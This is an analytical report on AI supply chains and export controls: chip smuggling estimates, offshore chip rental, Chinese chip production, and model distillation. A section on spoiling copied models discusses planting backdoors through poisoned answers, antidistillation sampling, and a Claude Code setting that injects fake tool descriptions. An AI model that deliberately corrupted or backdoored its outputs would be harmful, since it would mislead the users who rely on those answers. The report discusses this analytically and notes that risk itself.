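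Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April, rated the risk to Asian chip factories as low. By one estimate, chipmaking uses 24% of the world's helium. The two-thirds of supply that did not come from the Gulf could cover chipmakers' needs almost three times over if they outbid users such as hospitals and laboratories. South Korea said its helium reserves would last through June. The shock also came during a helium glut, according to Scientific American. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) lists recycling and long-term contracts among the other buffers.

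Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in Female Invest's *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*, expected Qatar to need four to five weeks to resume production once the war ended, and the supply chain to need another two to three months to recover.

Chipmakers could also afford expensive electricity. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, but Epoch AI thought power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten the factories. Revenue from contract chipmaking reached a record in the second quarter of 2026. Higher prices may explain part of that, but the industry does not seem short of essential supplies.

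Epoch AI was more concerned about data-centre construction. Existing sites would keep running, because a year's electricity for an H100 chip costs about $1,000 and renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. Planned sites are easier to cancel, and a rise of 10% to 20% in total costs could stop some in Europe and Asia. The United States was largely protected, since it produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full. The Asia Group pointed out that builders everywhere depend on transformers from South Korea and Japan and copper refined in China, and that the crisis put pressure on those suppliers too.

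The Gulf faced the greatest risk, because Iran struck data centres there and because the region's oil money helps pay for AI projects elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that the Gulf invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while the industry's total capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion. Epoch AI concluded that even a closure lasting many more months would not be a huge problem for AI unless the war grew much worse.

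Chipmakers did well in this crisis because they could outbid other buyers for the remaining supply. A deliberate embargo can remove that advantage. Under China's licensing system, an official decides who gets yttrium, and a Japanese toolmaker cannot get a licence by offering a higher price.

### How far advanced chips resemble these supplies

A cutoff of chips is in one respect easier to withstand than a cutoff of fuel, because AI chips keep working for years, whereas the German air force burned its fuel reserves in six months. But a chip reserve is hard to build because developers want to keep adding compute. If a country plans to triple its compute every year, a stockpile equal to all the compute it already runs would sustain that growth for about seven and a half months. By contrast, a warehouse could hold several years' supply of gallium or yttrium.

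Germany got through the 2022 gas cutoff by buying from other producers. A country that lost its advanced chips could not do the same, because only a handful of companies can do the hardest steps in making AI chips, whereas many countries sell gas. The United States can put pressure on all of those companies, so China has few alternative suppliers. The United States would be in a similar position if a war closed Taiwan's chip factories, except that it could still buy the machines to equip new ones.

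A chip factory takes years to build even when every supplier is willing to help. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Germany, by comparison, opened its first terminal for liquefied gas ten months after the invasion of Ukraine. A country that cannot buy lithography machines has to develop its own before it can build a comparable factory. Bombing would also do more lasting harm to a chip factory than it did to the factories at Schweinfurt, because modern chipmaking equipment is far more delicate than the machine tools there.

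On these three counts, an embargo on advanced chips looks more like the oil campaign than the ball-bearing raids. The resemblance seems weaker in how consistently the pressure is kept up. The United States dropped its ban on Nvidia's H20 after three months and later approved the much better H200. The Germans made good use of a four-month break in the raids on Schweinfurt.

Breaks in an embargo matter even more for AI because compute grows so fast. Suppose again that a country would triple its compute each year if it could buy freely. If an embargo blocks all purchases for the first two years and the country buys its usual amount in the third, it ends up with 70% of the compute it would have had without the embargo. If the embargo covers only the third year, it ends up with 33%. One year of embargo at the end does more harm than two at the beginning, so an attacker that relaxes its controls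 late loses most of what it has gained. Approving H200 sales to China might have had this effect if Beijing had not kept most of the chips out.

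## Estimates of smuggling, offshore computing and copied models

Developers can also get around an embargo while it is in force. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the American chips it wants can look for smuggled ones, rent chips in another country, or train its model on an American model's answers so that it needs fewer chips. The people who run these channels don't publish accounts, so every figure for their size is an estimate, some based on very little evidence.

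### Counting chips that left the legal supply chain

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to count smuggled chips. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, counting only chips that physically entered China. Smuggled chips have to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate from diversion and another from resale, then combined them.

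For diversion, it listed cases from indictments and press investigations. Twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two account for nearly nine-tenths of that: a scheme involving people at Super Micro, a Californian server maker (141,000), and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company (111,000).

The evidence for these two entries differs considerably. Federal prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to a front company. They allege specific shipments to China worth only $510 million, in April and May 2025, but also say that most of what the front company ordered ended up there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found when it catalogued the company's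 sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in a warehouse or with another customer in the region, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

Epoch AI then discounted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that 25% of smuggling has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which are loose comparisons at best. The method gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

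A median of 530,000 at a 25% detection rate implies about 132,500 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling after the discounts. Keeping that number fixed shows how much depends on the guess:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 166,000 |
| 60% | 221,000 |
| 40% | 331,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 10% | 1,325,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of eight, almost the whole width of the method's range. Epoch AI's main text gives the plausible detection rates as 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, so the upper limit is unsettled. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but a distribution with the median and range of its diversion model has roughly a one-in-five chance of a total below 300,000.

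### Counting dealers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Following an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

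A rough calculation using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 75 dealers with 1,560 chips each, gives 118,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which brings the total to 144,000. The full simulation gives a higher figure because a few very large dealers can raise the total. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in the three months of 2025 when the US banned H20 exports.

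Over both years, the dealer method gives a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The number of dealers is based on at least some reporting, but sales per dealer are close to guesswork, with the highest value sixty times the lowest.

Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range because an error in one draw often offsets an error in the other. But the methods share some evidence, and the same chips can appear in both. Giving each method some chance of being the right one would instead produce a 90% range that starts between 180,000 and 230,000 and ends between 1.6 and 2.3 million. That wider range seems to reflect the uncertainty more fairly.

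### Other estimates, and a gap in the trade records

Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI's medians are higher throughout (medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median for both):

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
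| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI estimates about 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk over the two years and assumes the average chip is about 19% more powerful. It also estimates that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the generation after the H100 and H200. Each estimate falls within the others' ranges, but this agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about dealers.

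Customs data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs, while the buyer breaks no Chinese law by importing the servers and has much less reason to lie.

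Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap suggests smuggling but does not prove it. $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the manufacturers' prices in Epoch AI's list, or perhaps 90,000 to 140,000 at black-market prices. Either amount would be a substantial part of 660,000 for a single route, and neither depends on a guess about detection.

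In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) also used trade data, along with Chinese government records and company registers. Kondi identified university purchases as another likely pathway, alongside shipment through Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of China's compute, which implies that legal imports and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million. Smuggling would then have raised the total by 55%. If compute triples every year, as in the earlier examples, that increase equals a little under five months of growth. It would be about two months at the low end of Epoch AI's range and nine at the high end. The smuggled chips are also scattered among many buyers, and no laboratory can train a model on all of them at once.

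### Front companies and dummy servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people over the Super Micro servers: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro could not legally have sold the servers to China without a licence. Prosecutors say that Company-1 had nowhere to put so many machines and that brokers sent most of them on to China.

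American officials sometimes visit foreign buyers to check that servers are where they should be. The defendants in one smuggling case allegedly prepared for these visits by setting out dummy copies of servers that had already gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case and connected the scheme to Megaspeed for the first time. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the diversion was partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for.

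Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarizes the charges. Super Micro stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025 because of compliance concerns. Liaw allegedly kept supplying it through Shao and asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, texting him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June. Prosecutors say that in July Liaw was urging Shao to order another 256 servers.

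Little of this has been proved. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to break export-control law. The plea is good evidence of a conspiracy but does not establish how many chips reached China. The Straits Times reports in *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and that Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", or Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

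Other cases follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) reports prosecutors' allegations that a fake property business in Tampa, Florida, moved hundreds of chips to China through Malaysia. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers a separate March 2026 prosecution over servers whose model number matches one of Super Micro's.

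### Whether Epoch AI counted some chips twice

The December charges link the two largest entries on Epoch AI's list. In April, Epoch AI treated them as separate because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different firms and Megaspeed reportedly bought its hardware from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres.

A chip belongs in both entries only if it arrived in a Super Micro server, appeared in Megaspeed's import records and then went missing. That could have happened, particularly before Super Micro cut Megaspeed off. Afterwards, front companies were allegedly used to keep Megaspeed's name off the paperwork, so their servers were less likely to appear in its import records. The largest order that prosecutors link to Megaspeed by number was for 1,000 servers, which would hold about 8,000 chips at eight per server. That is around 14,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of Epoch AI's list.

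If every missing Megaspeed chip were also in the Super Micro total, the list would shrink from 282,000 to 171,000. If the diversion median fell in proportion, it would drop from 530,000 to about 320,000. The actual drop would be smaller, because Epoch AI had already discounted the Megaspeed chips more heavily than the others. The dealer count would not change. Some double counting is possible, but nobody has shown it, and even complete overlap would leave the combined estimate well inside its published range.

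### What smuggled chips cost, and who is looking for them

Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer sold $50 million of chips for $103 million, and in a larger deal $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million. A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, which is a serious loss but far better than getting none. The American chip controls leak badly compared with China's yttrium controls, which have raised yttrium's price abroad more than a hundredfold.

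H200 server prices tripled in the year to October 2026, which may mean that smuggling is declining or only that Chinese developers want more chips. Epoch AI thought in April that the breakup of several large smuggling operations could reduce the number of chips getting through. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft expects smugglers to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe now that shipments to Southeast Asia need licences.

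Enforcement has been slower than the trade. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the alleged orders continued through 2025, and the first charges linking the company to diverted servers came in December 2026. Conspiring to break export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but that penalty deters less when two of the four defendants are out of reach.

Part of the delay may have come from inside the government. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on rented computing, and the Commerce Department published it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had pressed for action on Megaspeed for months.

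Nvidia could see more of the supply chain than most, and it earns money on every chip, wherever it ends up. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and noted that one of its systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that in December 2026 he told senators, with regret, that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He still maintained that Nvidia had no evidence against Megaspeed. Nvidia has since delayed a quarterly filing while it looks into possible export violations.

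The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require makers of controlled chips to include a way of verifying each chip's location. In one design, a computer at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A server that replies that quickly to a computer in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in Shenzhen. A dummy server would fail the test because it has no working chip to sign the reply.

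Such checks would do nothing about chips already in China. A smuggler could also disconnect a chip from the internet, although the manufacturer could then ask the registered buyer why it had stopped responding. The requirement also damages trust, as China's complaints about the H20 showed.

### Renting chips that stay abroad

Offshore rental has probably become a bigger channel than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports an estimate that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the November rule. In December, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast much slower growth, with Chinese cloud companies' overseas leasing doubling between 2026 and 2029.

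Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By Epoch AI's conversion, that is around 38,000 H100-equivalents. Carnegie also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that customers there often reserve capacity for five to seven years.

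The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed Megaspeed records of about $13.3 billion in agreements from 2024 and 2025, many with a Singapore unit of Alibaba. The total is a poor guide to the amount of computing because it mixes service contracts with loans, deposits and deals between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

In May, Carnegie described these arrangements as legal and open. Chinese companies seem to have expected that to change. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were hurrying to reserve chips days before the new rule appeared.

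The rule works through export licences, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access comes from American sites. ByteDance accounts for most of that American share. The Center expects the company to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. That is about 150,000 H100-equivalents, close to 13% of the 1 million in the October estimate.

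The range is wide because the amount is hard to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries to do so by elimination. It starts with American chip sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents, subtracts sales to China and to buyers that do not rent out chips, which leaves 16 million, and then subtracts the compute reserved for frontier laboratories, which leaves 11 million. ByteDance's share would be a little over 1% of that remainder, so a small error in any of the subtractions could be larger than the share itself.

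Some of this compute may have little to do with Chinese AI research. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, which needs its own servers. Carnegie also suggested that Chinese companies prefer to use compute outside the United States because American intelligence agencies can more easily monitor activity inside the country.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over foreign companies' remote use of controlled chips, which could also close the gap for American data centres. Cloud companies and Nvidia make money from these rentals. Huang told the Senate that there is "largely no difference" between using a chip remotely and having it, and called remote access a feature of past policy.

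He is about right when it comes to training a model, but the difference between smuggled chips and offshore computing is large for a government planning an embargo. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen keeps working whatever the United States does, while a cloud provider can close an account in an afternoon. China's offshore computing therefore weakens the controls now but also gives the United States something more to cut off. If a Chinese laboratory lost access to 1 million H100-equivalents just as it began its largest training run, the loss would be more sudden than any the chip export bans have caused.

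### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer opens accounts with an American provider, sends many questions on the subjects where its own model is weak, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes its model on the rest. The answers replace data that the developer would otherwise pay experts to write. They also replace some compute, because the model does not have to learn good methods through long trial and error.

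When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also reported how much a smaller model gains from training on R1's output. It fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step reasoning generated with R1. The smaller model then scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. The same small model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

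A much smaller set of examples can also help. In work led from Stanford the same year, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini and raised its score on that competition from 27% to 50%. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points, but a gain of seven questions is hard to dismiss.

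Both results concern mathematics, where a copier can check the answers, and both used long written-out reasoning, which American companies now mostly hide or summarise. Copying improves general knowledge less. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed human raters with their style but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the copied examples did not cover. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining, and a weak pretrained model has learned less.

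Anthropic published the most specific accusations in February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said that the companies had focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

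MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its small model, and more than enough to matter. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth the size of that training set, so it could have sharpened particular skills but can hardly explain DeepSeek's models as a whole. If an average answer ran to 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, all 16 million answers would cost about half a million dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

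OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month, saying that people linked to DeepSeek had hidden behind third-party services and written programs to collect its models' answers. In an April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. He acknowledged that the copies do not fully match the originals, although they can look comparable on selected tests.

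The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the White House's accusations. DeepSeek had earlier said that it did not deliberately train the model underlying R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible because such text is now common on the web. For the same reason, phrases typical of OpenAI's models are poor evidence of deliberate copying when they appear in a Chinese model's output.

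Anthropic and OpenAI identified the accounts from their own records, which outsiders cannot check. Both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. Anthropic cited the episode in arguing for those controls, saying that copying at scale also requires advanced chips. The argument is sound but incomplete. A developer still needs chips to pretrain a capable model and run it for customers, but distillation lets it get more from the chips it has, so the same embargo holds it back less.

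Distillation is mainly useful for catching up. A developer can copy only a model it can query, and American laboratories do not sell access to their strongest internal models. In a race to some decisive capability, a country that relied on copying alone might stay only months behind, but it would not lead, because it could start copying each model only after its rival had released it.

### Refusing to be copied, or spoiling the copy

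Providers mostly respond by making copying harder. They look for accounts that send similar questions in bulk, check who their customers are, block groups of linked accounts and show only summaries of a model's reasoning. These defences resemble those against smuggling, and copiers evade them much as smugglers do. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

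A provider could also contaminate the answers. In most of the training-data attacks described earlier, the hardest task was getting bad text into the rival's training set, but here the rival requests the text and deliberately trains on it. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be one in 64,000 of the 16 million exchanges.

Savani and colleagues tested a milder version in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. As a model writes, it usually has several acceptable choices for the next word. Their method favours choices that would make a model trained on the text worse, while keeping the answer useful to a human reader. Copies trained on this text performed worse than copies trained on normal answers. But stronger protection also makes the original model's answers less accurate for everyone, including honest customers.

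The nearest known case outside a laboratory came to light in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Developers who read the code found a setting that could add descriptions of non-existent tools to the system's requests, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would collect false data. This minor contamination would do little more than confuse a copied model about which tools it has. No American provider is publicly known to have planted a backdoor or a serious hidden fault in answers meant for a Chinese laboratory.

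Several things would limit such an attack. American and Chinese models rarely start from the same weights, so innocent-looking text probably couldn't carry a hidden trait between them. The provider would have to make the harmful material visible in the text, where the copier could find it, especially in programming and mathematics, where it can run the code or check the result before training on it. A copier that missed the material could return to its pretrained model and fine-tune again, losing weeks at most.

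A provider that corrupts its answers to sabotage copying would also risk harming other users. It can't be sure which accounts are fraudulent, and a network that mixes copying with ordinary use would pass the corrupted answers to paying customers. Many Chinese developers also release their models for anyone to download, and American companies build products on them, so a fault planted in a Chinese model could end up in American software.

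## Chinese chip production and the gap between models

Foreign suppliers can cut off access to rented chips and block accounts that copy their models, but they cannot take back chips China makes itself. Four years after the first broad American controls, Chinese companies make AI chips in large numbers, though far fewer than Chinese developers want.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend processors that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would produce 5.9 million chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%.

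### Why memory runs short before processors

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory again. If the memory is slow, the processor sits idle. Reading a prompt depends less on memory speed, because the chip can work on many tokens at once. Huawei seems to have planned its 2026 chips around this difference. It puts slower memory in a chip for reading prompts and saves high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for chips that also write answers.

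| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The chip counts are Epoch AI's median estimates. The right-hand column is a rough conversion that adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total. Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units and two-fifths of the compute.

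Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI has much weaker evidence for its figures on smuggled memory, which it inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls speculative.

Huawei had less trouble getting processors. It bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. He also cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI agrees that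 HBM was the bottleneck, but its figure for finished chips that year is about three times as high, at 800,000.

China's main hope for more HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That figure excludes chips with slower memory. With those chips included, Chinese memory supports about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

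The bottleneck then begins to shift from memory to the amount of compute paired with it. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it pairs 2.7 times as much compute with each gigabyte, so the overall gap in compute is nearly 200 times. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should narrow the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer designs will pair nine times as much compute with each gigabyte as Huawei's, so the overall gap will still be about 100 times. Extra memory, including smuggled memory, would therefore close only part of the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

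The chips are weak largely because of lithography. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors in China, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slow and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei could use larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

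Huawei's long-term answer is to stack layers of circuitry, which it is trying on phone chips first and plans to use for Ascends from 2030. The export controls have pushed Huawei towards methods they do not cover. Most of the tools for bonding two layers fall outside the controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Nvidia will probably ship stacked chips, with denser layers, two years before Huawei's stacked Ascends. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

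China has no similar shortage of places to put the chips. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity, data and research talent. In 2022 the Chinese government named Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of ten national data centre clusters, but the cheap power there is of little use without chips.

### China's total compute

Aqib Zakaria counted every source of supply for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

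| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk's count, including rental, gives China 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the world. Epoch AI puts China's share at about 10%. Rental probably explains most of the difference, because ChinaTalk's count without it is 1.8 million, or 9%. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a similar 1.9 million inside China, with more smuggled chips and fewer from other sources. A Federal Reserve note from October 2025 also gives China 14%, but that figure appears to come from a list of known large computing clusters, so its match with ChinaTalk's is probably a coincidence.

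In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. He also arrived at 2.8 million, without having seen Zakaria's result. But his calculation allows for idle chips twice, which makes the agreement less meaningful. He estimated that running models for users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents, raised this to 431,000 to allow for idle chips, added 128,000 for training, and then divided the sum by 20%, his estimate of the share of all Chinese chips in use. Dividing only the chips at work (237,000, plus an average of 34,000 for training) by 20% would give about 1.4 million. His own method gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million, depending on the share of chips in use.

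A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government measured 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual in China, and half as many if it measured 8-bit. The higher figure fits the estimates of 1.8 to 1.9 million for chips inside the country.

China's share of the world's compute is probably shrinking. Nvidia's 2026 output alone exceeds the world's total compute before that year. If Chinese companies add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia adds 23 million, the share inside China falls from 9% to about 7%. Part of the shortage is Beijing's choice, since the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's whole output for the year.

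### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure the lag as the time since an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index for this, which combines many tests and allows for their difficulty. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes similar work on hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

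| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3, July 2026 (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |

The last two rows both describe Kimi K3. The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 is very good. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to general ability because it covers more subjects, including advanced mathematics, at which Kimi K3 scored below an American model seven months older. By that index, the lag in July was about five months. Epoch AI also found that the best models with freely downloadable weights, many of them Chinese,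 had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The lag is also shortest on the day a Chinese model is released, because it then grows until the next one appears. According to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index in October. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

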